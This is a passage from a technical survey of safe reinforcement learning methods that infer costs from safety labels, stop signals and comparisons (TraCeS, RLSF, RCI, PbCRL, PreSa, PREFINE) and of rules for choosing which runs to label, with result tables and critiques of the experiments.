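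The strictness of the sum seems to help in practice. Low and Kumar tried a version that adjusted the Lagrange multiplier using the original product instead. This version set the multiplier too low, so it missed the target of 90% acceptable runs on all seven simulated-robot tasks.

### Results on twelve simulated tasks

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on four circling tasks, four tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit, and four in which a robot runs along an avenue between safety boundaries. Each unsafe step had a cost of 1, and the hidden cost limit was 25 in every task.

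The experiments compared TraCeS with RLSF, which was given the limit, and with a simpler "cost-threshold" baseline that, like TraCeS, had to learn everything from labels. The baseline estimates a cost for each step separately, adds the costs up and compares the total with a learned threshold. Each cell below gives the reward, the true cost and, where a method used labels, the number of labeled runs, all averaged over eight training runs.

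| Task | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | TraCeS | RLSF | Cost-threshold baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle 1 | 46.6; 21.5 | 43.2; 16.2; 5,830 | 41.9; 1.6; 3,244 | 40.2; 25.3; 12,000 |
| Point Circle 2 | 41.7; 29.1 | 41.1; 19.8; 5,465 | 39.9; 2.6; 3,422 | 40.2; 22.7; 12,000 |
| Car Circle 1 | 18.3; 23.5 | 17.4; 11.3; 4,005 | 14.3; 33.8; 7,479 | 18.0; 28.2; 12,000 |
| Car Circle 2 | 16.2; 28.3 | 15.2; 11.9; 4,341 | 13.7; 20.2; 7,601 | 15.3; 44.0; 12,000 |
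| Ant | 3,313; 14.4 | 2,885; 19.5; 4,657 | 2,221; 5.8; 9,036 | 3,097; 20.3; 6,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008; 2.1 | 2,373; 22.4; 2,749 | 2,469; 0.5; 4,349 | 2,624; 99.7; 6,000 |
| Hopper | 1,046; 29.1 | 1,611; 17.1; 2,993 | 1,578; 20.4; 6,690 | 1,620; 284.2; 6,000 |
| Walker2d | 2,682; 10.3 | 2,211; 24.1; 5,735 | 2,798; 0.3; 15,227 | 2,491; 16.7; 6,000 |
| AntRun | 684; 25.4 | 591; 21.4; 6,521 | not run | 655; 33.3; 6,000 |
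| BallRun | 580; 17.8 | 457; 24.7; 2,627 | not run | 486; 35.3; 6,000 |
| CarRun | 578; 22.0 | 568; 23.3; 8,832 | not run | 569; 13.3; 6,000 |
| DroneRun | 459; 33.2 | 440; 13.6; 3,494 | not run | 446; 18.1; 6,000 |

TraCeS kept its average cost under 25 on all twelve tasks. The baseline managed this on only five, though on four of those it also earned more reward than TraCeS. The difference was clearest when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labeled runs per task, TraCeS still stayed under 25 everywhere, while the baseline did so on two tasks and averaged 487 on Hopper. (The counts exclude the data used for pretraining.)

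RLSF's released code doesn't support the last four tasks. TraCeS earned more reward on six of the other eight, but RLSF was safer and earned more reward on the other two, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. RLSF also used more labels on those two tasks, with 2.7 times as many on Walker2d. Low and colleagues therefore ran TraCeS again on Walker2d with 10,000 labeled runs. Its reward rose from 2,211 to 2,329, still 17% below RLSF's, so the extra labels probably explain only a small part of the gap. RLSF achieved these results even though the labels didn't follow the rule it was designed for.

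TraCeS aims for 90% of runs to be acceptable, but the tables report average cost, so they don't show whether it meets that target. BallRun's average of 24.7 could come from nearly every run ending just under 25, which would meet the target, or from a mixture of very safe runs and many unacceptable ones. The target does affect behavior, since lowering p to 0.5 raised the average cost above 25 on all four tasks that Low and colleagues tried.

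### How closely the blame fits the violation

To see where the learned costs fall, Low and colleagues found the first step at which each run's total true cost passed 25. They divided the average learned cost in five-step windows around that step by the average for the whole run. On Walker2d, Ant, BallRun and CarRun, the ratio was mostly well above 1 near that step. Steps with no true cost tended to have below-average learned costs.

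This is weak evidence that the estimator can assign blame on BallRun and CarRun, because the training labels came every fifth step and already placed each violation within a five-step window. The evidence is stronger on Walker2d and Ant, where the labels were 20 steps apart.

A peak at the crossing also shows when a run became unacceptable, but not why. When the limit is 25, a run fails at its 26th costly step, but each of the first 25 contributed just as much. An estimator that assigns most of the cost to the 26th step has learned the labels correctly without recovering the true cost. Low and colleagues accept this and describe the learned costs as signals for control. The policy can still behave sensibly because the summary gives it information about how much harm the run has accumulated.

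Moving the labels further apart makes blame harder to assign, but the effect on reward and cost varied by task. With 1,000 labeled runs, going from a label every 20 steps to one every 100 raised Ant's reward from 2,522 to 2,803 and slightly reduced its cost. On Walker2d, the reward fell from 1,657 to 1,380 and the cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0. Low and colleagues suggest that a fast Walker2d gait is close to the safety boundary, where small errors in assigning blame matter more.

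With 5,000 runs, each given a single label at the end, Ant and CarRun stayed under the limit, but AntRun and HalfCheetah exceeded it, averaging 26.6 and 50.8. Labels on whole runs can therefore be enough, but not on every task.

### Stop signals as labels

Violations are irreversible, so once one of the fifty checkpoint labels on a 1,000-step run is "unacceptable", all the later ones are too. Marking only the first "unacceptable" checkpoint would give the same information. In effect, TraCeS learns from a signal that locates the violation to within 20 steps.

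The stop signals in RCI come from a line of work that includes a study by Poletti and colleagues. In their test with a simulated teacher, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among five fixed hazards. After 100 rounds of ten teacher responses each, the robot collected about five times the reward of the best agent trained without a teacher.

RCI simplifies this setting by having the labeler stop a run at the first violation and discard everything after it. A stopped run has a total cost of 1 and any other run 0, so a policy's average cost is the share of its runs that were stopped. Limiting the average cost therefore limits how often runs contain a violation, and RCI doesn't need TraCeS's step from a product to a sum.

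Real people tend to stop the robot early, which would change what that share means, because a run stopped before any violation would still have a cost of 1. The method would then limit how often the robot alarms its supervisor, which may be reasonable but is a different goal from limiting violations.

### RCI and changes in the predicted outcome

Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) describe RCI in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*. It is an offline method, so the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded runs and never asks for another label. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a kind of recurrent network, reads each run and predicts whether it will end in a stop. Let $v_t$ be its prediction after step t, with $v_{-1} = 0$, and let u be 1 if the run did end in a stop and 0 if not. Each step costs the change in the prediction, and the final step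 T also takes a correction:

$$\hat c_t = v_t - v_{t-1} \quad (t < T), \qquad \hat c_T = v_T - v_{T-1} + (u - v_T)$$

For the unsafe laundry trip, the differences are 0.1, 0, 0.6 and 0.2. The final prediction was 0.9 and the outcome was 1, so another 0.1 goes to the edge.

| Stage of the trip | Predicted chance of a violation | RCI cost | TraCeS cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry room | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
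| Corridor | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Landing | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.10 |
| Stair edge | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.1 | 1.10 |
| Total | | 1 | 2.30 |

RCI assigns twice as much blame to the landing as to the edge, while TraCeS assigns them equal blame. The difference between the methods grows as a violation becomes more certain. If the probability of a violation rose from 0.9 to 0.99, RCI would assign a cost of 0.09 and TraCeS a cost of 2.30.

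RCI and TraCeS also treat a near miss differently. If the robot turns back on the landing and the prediction falls from 0.7 to 0.1, RCI gives that step a cost of −0.6. When the trip ends safely, the correction subtracts the remaining 0.1, and the total is zero. In TraCeS, later steps can't cancel earlier cost, because the factors can't exceed 1.

The table uses the same predictions for both methods to show the arithmetic, but the two networks learn to predict different things. RCI's network estimates whether the run will go wrong, and TraCeS's estimates whether it already has. A robot on the landing may well be about to fall but hasn't yet, so a well-trained TraCeS estimator would assign most of the cost to the edge.

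### Why a bad predictor also passes the equivalence theorem

Gelo and colleagues prove that their redistributed costs leave the original problem unchanged. The same policies meet the limit, and the same policy is best. The proof takes one line, because in the sum over a run every prediction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \hat c_t = v_T + (u - v_T) = u$$

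If the total cost of every run is unchanged, so is the average cost of every policy. This is true however accurate the predictions are, because they cancel out in the total. The theorem therefore holds even for a network that always predicts the same value. If that value is 0, the whole cost falls on the last step, where the stop signal was originally. If it is 0.9, the network assigns a cost of 0.9 for being in the laundry room, then adds 0.1 at the end of an unsafe trip or subtracts 0.9 at the end of a safe one.

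The theorem therefore can't show that the blame is well placed, as Gelo and colleagues acknowledge in a remark. But placing it well is the only reason to redistribute the cost. An agent learns an action's future cost more easily if the cost signal comes soon after the action, and a misplaced signal doesn't help.

The proof also adds up costs without discounting them. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost 50 steps earlier makes it count 1.65 times as much, so the totals no longer match exactly.

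*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method of differences for delayed rewards and proved the corresponding theorem. It also identified a way blame can be misassigned, called explaining away. Suppose an overloaded basket makes the robot lurch off the landing. By the end of the trip, the robot's position at the edge predicts the stop perfectly, so the network can ignore the basket, and the loading step gets no blame. *RUDDER*'s remedy is to feed the network the changes between successive states, so that the last input doesn't contain all the information needed to predict the outcome, and to have the network predict the outcome at every step. The loss that Gelo and colleagues give compares only the final prediction with the label, which on its own would let the network predict the stop only once the robot is at the edge.

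### Driving and reaching experiments

Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical danger zone. Each dataset contained 5,000 runs. Many were unsafe because the agents that produced them had learned the task without regard to safety. A script stopped each run at the first violation, which on the highway meant coming within 0.2 units of another vehicle.

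The experiments compared RCI with three alternatives built on the same offline learning algorithm. One ignored safety, one left the cost on the final step, and one used a classifier to estimate how likely a step was to appear in an unsafe run or to end one. RCI reduced violations roughly fivefold on both tasks. On the highway task, the reduction also held when the recorded runs came from random driving or a mix of random and skilled driving.

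A statistical test found no significant loss of reward on the highway (p = 0.35). The figures are consistent with a comparison of five training runs with five others. A test that small would miss a real loss of one standard deviation about 70% of the time, so it can't rule out a moderate loss.

The choice of policy also helped the results. For each method, the researchers trained policies under five cost limits and evaluated the one with the fewest violations. This is fair to all the methods, but someone with only a set of recorded runs couldn't make that choice without running the other policies and risking violations. Under the strictest limits, the car in the highway task kept its distance from traffic but then left the road.

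As evidence about blame, Gelo and colleagues map the future cost that each agent learned to expect at different places on the road. When the cost stays on the final step, the map is almost blank except at the point of collision. With RCI, the expected cost rises gradually as the car approaches traffic, as a useful warning should. But an accurate map of future cost would rise on the approach even if all the blame were at the collision. The map therefore shows that the agent learned to anticipate danger, but more than one way of placing the cost could lead to that.

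Gelo and colleagues conclude that stop signals contain enough information for safe offline learning. Their experiments support this for signals from a script that always stops at the first violation. They didn't compare RCI with TraCeS or RLSF, because both need new labels during training.

### Blame follows correlation

Even with a perfect predictor, blame can fall on the wrong place. In the 100 laundry trips, the chance of ending in a stop is 0.20 at the start, 0.78 (18 in 23) on the landing and 1 at the edge. An ideal version of RCI would therefore assign blame of 0.20 to the start, 0.58 to the landing and 0.22 to the edge. The landing is harmless, yet it gets more than twice the blame of the edge. Gelo and colleagues say that the method finds risky situations, which need not be the actions that cause harm.

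TraCeS avoids this mistake only because five trips crossed the landing safely, or because a checkpoint label came between the landing and the edge. Without either, the landing's cost would depend on how the network happened to generalize. Low and colleagues explain that a step gets a high cost when it is disproportionately associated with rejected runs, so this cost also reflects a correlation. If a warning light on the robot came on just before most falls, both methods could assign a high cost to the light. The robot might then learn to approach the stairs at an angle its sensor doesn't register.

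In *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, Selvakumar (2026) tried to identify causes directly on a toy watch-repair problem in which the first decision determines the payoff 50 steps later. The method counts how often each part of the state changes under each action, and gives credit only where the action makes a significant difference. It reached 95% correct decisions after 1,532 episodes on average, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER. But the problem had only two actions and a few fully visible variables. Selvakumar judged the same test intractable for a language-model agent and used a rule of thumb instead. The test also detects what an action changes, not whether the change is harmful, so stepping onto the landing would pass it.

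A learner needs trips that cross the landing or the edge but not both to distinguish between them. TraCeS can collect labels for such trips as the policy changes, if the robot still visits that area. RCI has only its recorded runs, and if none of them includes a safe crossing, more training won't add one.

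## Experiments with costs learned from safety comparisons

A cost model trained on correct comparisons and safe/unsafe labels can still underestimate the mean cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* measured the effect by training agents on costs learned from comparisons and then checking the agents' true costs.

### A few very costly runs

Because one collision often leads to others, most runs in the paper's navigation tasks are cheap and a few are very expensive. The paper calls such costs heavy-tailed. (Runs last only 1,000 steps, so the tail is long rather than unlimited.)

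In the paper's plot of costs for 5,000 trajectories from the Goal task, the true costs have a long right tail and a mean above the safety threshold. The Bradley-Terry model's costs for the same trajectories are roughly symmetric, with a mean below the threshold. An agent that relied on the model's costs would therefore treat this behavior as safe enough.

### The dead zone

The paper's remedy is Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL). It starts from the combined loss for comparisons and labels, in which an unsafe trajectory contributes −log σ(Ĉ), and subtracts a margin δ, the dead zone:

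$$\mathcal L_{\text{unsafe}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat C(\tau) - \delta\big)$$

The loss term for safe trajectories stays the same. For unsafe trajectories, the gradient that raises the cost has magnitude σ(δ − Ĉ) instead of σ(−Ĉ). With δ at 1, this magnitude increases from 0.50 to 0.73 at a cost of 0, and from 0.05 to 0.12 at a cost of 3. If a fifth of a policy's trajectories are unsafe and the learned cost of each rises by 1, the policy's mean cost rises by 0.2, and the agent must behave more safely to bring the mean back to zero.

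PbCRL keeps δ at 1 while it pretrains the cost model. During policy training, it adjusts δ so that the share of trajectories with a predicted cost above zero matches the share labeled unsafe. This adjustment can correct how many trajectories are over the threshold, but it doesn't measure how far over they are.

The paper proves that, under gradient descent on the safety term alone, every unsafe trajectory has a higher learned cost with the dead zone than without it. The learned cost distribution therefore has a heavier right tail, meaning that for any positive z, a larger share of trajectories has a cost of at least z.

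The resulting tail may not match the true costs, however. The theorem holds for every positive δ, including one that makes the mean far too high. The upward push also depends only on the label and the current learned cost, so a scraped banister and a fall down the stairs get the same push if their learned costs are equal. In the setting of the proof, with small updates, the extra cost approaches δ and never exceeds it. With δ = 1, trajectories with true costs of 30 and 200 would each gain at most 1. The dead zone raises the costs of unsafe trajectories together, so any lengthening of the tail has to come from the comparisons or from how the network generalizes, which the proof leaves out.

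PbCRL also adds a term that lowers the loss when the predicted costs in a batch vary more. The agent learns from differences in cost, so a model that gives every trajectory nearly the same cost provides little guidance. The paper's derivation shows that more variance raises an upper bound on the size of a policy update, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee a larger or better update. On Goal, removing the term left the final true cost almost unchanged but cut the reward from 23.4 to 20.7. Giving the term ten times its usual weight cut the reward to 6.5.

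### True costs against the limit

The main baseline is a plain Bradley-Terry model adapted from Safe RLHF. This baseline uses comparisons and safety labels but has no dead zone or variance term. Each cell gives the reward, then the true cost, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Limit | PPO-Lagrangian with true cost | PbCRL | Plain Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 23.50; 20.7 | 23.41; 18.5 | 24.26; 27.0 |
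| Push | 35 | 4.77; 36.2 | 3.20; 34.9 | 4.09; 41.9 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96; 38.3 | 8.73; 37.5 | 9.01; 50.8 |

On the three tasks, the plain model's agents exceeded the limit by 35%, 20% and 27%, while PbCRL's agents stayed just under it. PbCRL's margins are small compared with the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 5.7 on Button), so some runs probably exceeded the limit. On Push, PbCRL also earned a third less reward than training with the known cost.

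The plain model's failure came mostly from its learned costs rather than from the Lagrangian method. On Goal and Button, agents trained with it had mean learned costs of 0.12 and −0.51, so they had essentially met the learned limit of zero. On Push, the learned cost was still 1.62, and incomplete policy training may explain part of the excess. Accuracy on safety labels would not have revealed the problem, because on Button the plain model classified 82% of trajectories correctly, compared with 80% for PbCRL's model.

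On three running tasks, where the robot must keep below a set speed, the dead zone mattered less. Under a limit of 5, the plain model's agents had costs of 5.6, 4.9 and 5.9. They met the limit only on Walker2d, where they also earned more reward than PbCRL's agents. With a single limit of 20 for all six tasks, the plain model's agents exceeded it on every task, while PbCRL's exceeded it on two, by less than 1 each time.

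A program computed all of these labels from the true cost, and the paper lists the assumption of error-free feedback as a limitation. PbCRL also had the advantage that 18,000 of its 20,000 queries concerned trajectories from a PPO-Lagrangian agent trained on the true cost. Such an agent tends to operate near the true limit, where labels are most informative, but training one requires already having the cost function.

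### Is the dead zone just extra caution?

The paper also varied δ and left the rest of PbCRL unchanged. It compared the learned and true cost distributions using the 2-Wasserstein distance. For two equally large sets of costs, this is the root mean square of the differences between costs paired in sorted order.

| Dead zone δ | Goal: reward; true cost (limit 20) | Goal: distance | Push: reward; true cost (limit 35) | Push: distance |
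|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.55; 28.1 | 38.9 | 4.15; 42.5 | 36.1 |
| 0.1 | 24.79; 27.5 | 33.5 | 3.81; 40.3 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 23.41; 18.5 | 16.8 | 3.20; 34.9 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 22.51; 16.5 | 29.1 | 2.96; 30.9 | 23.6 |

With δ set to 0, PbCRL exceeded the limits about as badly as the plain model did, even though it had the same favorable pretraining data as before. So the improvement came from the dead zone rather than the data.

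The distance is smallest at the value of δ that brings the true cost just under the limit, which supports the paper's explanation. In the main comparison, PbCRL's distances were also about half the plain model's, at 16.8 against 42.7 on Goal, 20.3 against 36.5 on Push and 44.3 against 78.8 on Button. These figures depend on how one converts learned costs into true ones, because a learned cost has no natural unit. A more serious limitation is that calculating the distance requires the true costs, so engineers with only human labels could not use it to find that 1 was a good value of δ and 2 was too large.

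An experiment on one task, Goal, gives some evidence that the dead zone does more than tighten the limit. The table alone doesn't show this, because its results could also occur if δ only adjusted caution and 1 happened to be a good setting. In that case, a stricter limit should work just as well. When the plain model was trained with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20, the true cost fell, but the balance of reward and safety remained worse than PbCRL's.

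The paper adds that engineers couldn't lower the limit in practice, because it exists only in the labelers' judgments. However, they could require the mean learned cost to be below a number such as −0.5 instead of zero. That number would need tuning, as the initial δ does.

### Training the policy on the answers directly

PbCRL repairs the cost model, whereas *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2025) does without one. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar argue that learning a reward and a cost before the policy lets errors compound, because errors in both models carry over to the policy and constrained training adds more. They consider this tolerable for a language model that makes one decision per prompt, but not for a robot that makes hundreds of dependent decisions.

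Their method, PreSa, learns from a fixed set of recorded segments. People say which of two segments did the task better and label each one safe or unsafe, so it needs no safety comparisons. PreSa first trains a reference policy, π_ref, to imitate all the recordings. It then gives every segment a score that depends on how much more likely the new policy is to take the recorded actions:

$$\psi(\tau) = \beta \sum_t \gamma^t \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

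The constant β sets the scale. Write τ₁ for the segment that did the task better, τ₂ for the other, z for the average score, and y for a label that is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. PreSa solves

$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb E\Big[-\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta}\big[\psi(\tau_1) - \psi(\tau_2)\big]\Big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb E\big[\sigma\big(y\,[\psi(\tau) - z]\big)\big] \ge \kappa$$

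where α is a second scale constant and κ is 0.9 or 0.95 in most tests. The constraint requires the scores to classify the labels confidently. Suppose a safe segment has two steps and the new policy doubles the probability of both actions. With β and γ at 1, its score is 2 log 2, or 1.39, and if the average score is zero, its predicted chance of being safe is 80%. A Lagrange multiplier balances the two parts, but no step requires a reward or cost model.

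Task comparisons and safety labels both train the same score. If a fast laundry trip along the top step does the task better than a slow trip by the wall, the comparison raises the fast trip's score while the safety label lowers it. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the two objectives can conflict and rely on the multiplier to balance them. Because the score covers a whole segment, an "unsafe" label makes every action in the segment less likely, including the harmless ones.

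Gong and colleagues also prove that the average in the constraint generalizes from the recordings to new segments. One part of the error bound is about 0.01 for 20,000 labeled segments at 95% confidence, and another part grows with the complexity of the policy class. They conclude that a policy that looks safe on the data will, with high confidence, stay safe in use. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because it assumes the new segments come from the same source as the recorded ones, and a new policy produces its own segments.

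### Results on 38 recorded tasks

For each task, a program labeled 10,000 pairs of segments using the true reward and cost. Gong and colleagues compared PreSa with two versions of the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which generates actions with a sequence model. One version had the true reward and cost, and the other learned both from feedback, as in Safe RLHF. Another baseline imitated the safe recordings. The table gives cost as a multiple of the limit, so a policy is safe if its cost is below 1.

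| Method | Safety Gym, 21 tasks: reward; cost | Bullet Gym, 8 tasks: reward; cost | MetaDrive, 9 tasks: reward; cost | Tasks under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 0.25; 1.23 | 0.41; 0.81 | 0.32; 0.51 | 31 |
| CDT with learned reward and cost | 0.32; 1.70 | 0.59; 1.49 | 0.37; 1.25 | 11 |
| CDT with true reward and cost | 0.54; 1.06 | 0.68; 1.04 | 0.42; 0.80 | 21 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.34; 0.75 | 0.52; 0.82 | 0.18; 0.58 | 31 |

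PreSa was much safer than CDT with learned models, but it earned less reward. In the paper's main table, PreSa has an average cost of 0.78 over ten selected Safety Gym tasks. Over all 21 tasks, its average cost is above the limit, largely because of two running tasks with costs of 5.89 and 4.11.

Plain imitation did about as well as PreSa. Gong and colleagues class it among the methods that have access to the true cost, but it only needs each trajectory labeled safe or unsafe, which a person could do. When they imitated the labeled safe segments instead, average costs rose to 1.34 on Safety Gym and 2.11 on Bullet Gym.

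Reward comparisons helped even when the better segment was unsafe. When Gong and colleagues removed all such pairs, the average reward on Bullet Gym fell from 0.41 to 0.05 and the cost rose from 0.81 to 1.77.

Another small test used human feedback on simulated driving through an intersection and a U-turn. Human evaluators, who didn't know which method had produced each drive, judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe, compared with 63% for CDT with learned models. A policy trained on a single overall preference, covering task and safety together, reached 77%. With ten trajectories per method across three seeds, the test was too small to distinguish 77% from 85%.

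### Fine-tuning a finished policy

PreSa still trains its policy from recordings of mixed quality. *PREFINE* (Verma, Kulur and colleagues, 2026) starts with a policy that does its task well but unsafely, and adjusts it using 100 low-cost trajectories and 20 high-cost ones.

Their loss comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training language models on comparisons without a reward model. DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but two recorded trajectories rarely pass through exactly the same state. PREFINE therefore takes a state s and action a⁺ from a low-cost trajectory and samples a rival action a⁻ from the current policy. It minimizes

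$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\Big]\Big) - \lambda \log \pi(a^+ \mid s)$$

For high-cost trajectories, the roles are reversed, so the recorded action is a⁻ and the last term, which is ordinary imitation, disappears. Without that term, the comparison can improve even as both actions become less likely, as long as the probability of a⁻ falls faster. When Verma and colleagues removed the imitation term, the reward collapsed within the first 10,000 updates.

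PREFINE assumes that an action from a low-cost trajectory is better than the one the policy would take, but nobody compares the two actions, and the assumption is often false. By Verma and colleagues' own measure, 70% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah had mismatched labels early in training and 62% did later. On Walker2d, the share fell from 54% to 38%. PREFINE relies on its imitation term to limit the harm from these mismatched labels.

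The results are nevertheless good. On 12 tasks, again with trajectories sorted by their true cost, the average cost fell from 5.65 times the limit to 0.36 times, and only CarCircle stayed over the limit, at 1.23 times. Training took about 1.5 hours, compared with more than ten for two of the baselines. Across all 12 tasks, the policies lost about a quarter of their reward. The reward stayed at 0.93 on AntVelocity but fell from 0.95 to 0.41 on BallRun, so Verma and colleagues' claim that PREFINE retains expert-level performance does not hold for every task.

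### What a separate cost is worth

The best evidence for Gong and colleagues' argument is the comparison between the two versions of CDT. With the same kind of policy learner, replacing the true reward and cost with learned ones reduced the number of tasks under the limit from 21 to 11, so errors in the learned models clearly do harm. But PreSa kept 20 more tasks under the limit than the learned version, and about half of that lead remains when CDT uses the true reward and cost, so part of the gap comes from CDT itself. The experiments also don't show that errors grow with the length of a task, as they would if they compounded.

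PbCRL shows that the two-stage approach can work, at least when the agent can practice in a simulator and get new labels as it learns. An agent trained only on recordings can't correct its cost model this way, so the case for direct training is stronger.

However, direct training makes the limit harder to control. On PreSa's DroneCircle task, raising the limit from 10 to 40 changed the labels of only about 6% of segments. The policy's true cost was 13.4 under the limit of 10 and 11.6 under the limit of 40, so it violated the first limit and left most of the second unused. An agent with a separate cost can measure how far it is below the limit and use the remaining allowance.

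A cost model can also be checked by looking at its predictions. On Goal, these showed that RLSF earned so little reward because it overestimated costs. PreSa's score can't be used for the same check because it combines safety with task performance and reflects how one policy tends to behave, not how harmful the behavior is.

The remaining advantage, conjectured by Ray and colleagues, is that a cost can be reused in other tasks, whereas a finished policy usually can't. None of the three papers trained a second agent on a learned cost, so their experiments don't show how well reuse would work.

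## Experiments on which behavior to send for labeling

A simulated laundry robot can make 10,000 trips in the time it takes a person to watch 200. If 1% of the trips are unsafe, 200 trips chosen at random will contain about two unsafe ones, and most of the other labels will match what the cost model already predicts. Ideally, software would pick the trips whose labels would improve the cost model most. Chirra and colleagues note that calculating this improvement exactly is intractable, so practical rules rank trips by a measure that is easier to compute.

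### Random choice, entropy and disagreement

Random choice needs no model and is the baseline for every other rule.

Entropy sampling looks for trips on which the cost model is unsure. If the model gives a step probability p of being safe, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

which is highest, at 0.69, when p is ½, and falls to zero as the model becomes certain. In the version that Chirra and colleagues tested, software averages the entropy over all the steps of a trajectory and sends the highest-scoring trajectories to the labeler. The average can hide a brief danger. A 1,000-step trip with one step at 50% and the rest at 99% scores 0.057, while a trip with every step at 98% scores 0.098 and goes to the labeler first.

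Disagreement sampling compares several models that all fit the existing labels. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (2026) describes a system that learns search patterns for trajectories, and it chooses the next trajectory z to label by

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \Big| J(z) - \tfrac12 \Big|$$

where J(z) is the share of the remaining candidate patterns that match z. As in SABRE, each answer eliminates the candidates it contradicts. The questions stop when the rest agree on all the unlabeled trajectories. If every question splits the candidates evenly, ten answers reduce a thousand candidates to one. Neural networks don't come as a finite list of candidates, so engineers usually train several from different starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. Chirra and colleagues avoided this because of the computing cost.

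### RLSF's rule for unfamiliar states

A cost model is most likely to be wrong in states it has never seen labeled, so RLSF counts those states directly. Exact counts would be useless for a robot with continuous sensor readings, because no state ever repeats exactly. RLSF therefore groups similar states with SimHash, which turns a state s into a short code of pluses and minuses:

$$\phi(s) = \mathrm{sign}(A s)$$

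The matrix A has n rows of random numbers. The sign of each row's product with the state becomes one character of the code, so more rows give finer groups. Suppose the state consists of the robot's speed and load, and the rows are (1.2, −0.5) and (−0.3, 0.8). At speed 1 with load 2, the products are 0.2 and 1.3, so the code is ++. At the same speed with load 3, they are −0.3 and 2.1, so the code is −+.

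After each round of trips, RLSF does the following:

1. It looks up the code of every state in a trip and counts how many states have a code that no labeled trip contained.
2. If at least e states are new in this sense, it shows the trip to the evaluator.
3. It adds the labeled trip's codes to the record, so similar trips no longer count as new.

Labeling stops once the robot no longer reaches new states. The rule ignores actions because performance was worse when it counted new combinations of state and action. The published pseudocode reverses the rule's condition and requires states whose count is above zero. That version would never select a trip, because every count starts at zero. The description here therefore follows the paper's text.

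The other rules need a schedule that sets how many labels each round gets. With 2,000 labels and 100 rounds, a uniform schedule gives each round 20. A schedule that decreases in proportion to 1/t gives 386 to the first round, 39 to the tenth and 4 to the last. Chirra and colleagues tested random and entropy sampling with both schedules and a budget of 2,000 queries, using three random seeds. The novelty rule used about 1,950 queries on average. Entropy sampling did better than random sampling, the decreasing schedule did better than the uniform one, and the novelty rule did better than all four combinations.

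Part of the novelty rule's advantage may come from timing, because the rule sends many queries early and few later, and the experiment showed that timing matters. Giving random sampling as many queries in each round as the novelty rule would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of which behavior was chosen. The comparison also left out selection by disagreement between networks.

Another test supports the reasoning behind the rule. After 250,000 training steps, the cost model predicted labels over the next 50,000 steps less accurately for novel trajectories than for familiar ones. But each step had the same label as its whole trajectory, so some of the apparent errors may have been harmless steps that the model correctly judged safe.

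A practical drawback is that nobody can set the number of labels in advance. The rule selected about 650 runs on the swimmer task and nearly 7,900 on Point Goal. Low and colleagues wanted to compare methods at 1,000 labels each, but found no simple way to limit RLSF to that number.

### TraCeS's rule of relative spread

The TraCeS estimator predicts a range of possible costs for each step. Low and colleagues use the coefficient of variation (CV), which divides the spread of a trajectory's total cost by its mean:

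$$\mathrm{CV}(\tau) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}[\hat c_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb E[\hat c_t]}$$

The software collects a batch of training runs, sends those with the highest CV for labeling, and discards the rest. Suppose one run has a predicted cost of 10 with a spread of 2, and another has a predicted cost of 0.5 with a spread of 0.5. In TraCeS, a cost of 10 means the run is almost certainly unacceptable, and a cost of 0.5 means there is a 61% chance that it is acceptable. Dividing spread by cost gives CVs of 0.2 and 1, so the software sends the second, more doubtful run for labeling.

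Dividing the spread by the predicted cost can also mislead. A trip with a predicted cost of 0.001 and a spread of 0.005 has a CV of 5, although it is almost certainly acceptable. Independent errors also partly cancel, so if every step has the same CV, a cost divided evenly among 100 steps has a tenth of the CV of the same cost in one step. The rule therefore favors runs whose predicted cost is concentrated in a few steps.

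To test the rule, Low and colleagues trained TraCeS with either 1,000 labeled runs chosen by CV or 1,000 chosen at random. They used the same 12 tasks and hidden limit of 25 as in their main experiments. The table gives the reward followed by the true cost for six of the tasks, averaged over eight training runs.

| Task | Random choice | Highest CV |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,293; 31.1 | 1,426; 18.0 |
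| BallRun | 402; 30.8 | 414; 24.3 |
| Ant | 2,498; 20.1 | 2,522; 16.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,361; 18.9 | 1,657; 22.6 |
| Car Circle 2 | 14.3; 14.8 | 15.1; 22.6 |
| Point Circle 2 | 40.8; 17.0 | 39.5; 22.1 |

CV selection met the limit on all 12 tasks, while random choice exceeded it only on Hopper and BallRun. Low and colleagues explain that early runs on those two tasks can contain large, concentrated violations, and that selecting for high CV tends to pick out such runs. The evidence is stronger for BallRun, where the difference in cost is 2.7 standard errors, than for Hopper, where it is 1.6 because costs under random choice varied widely between training runs.

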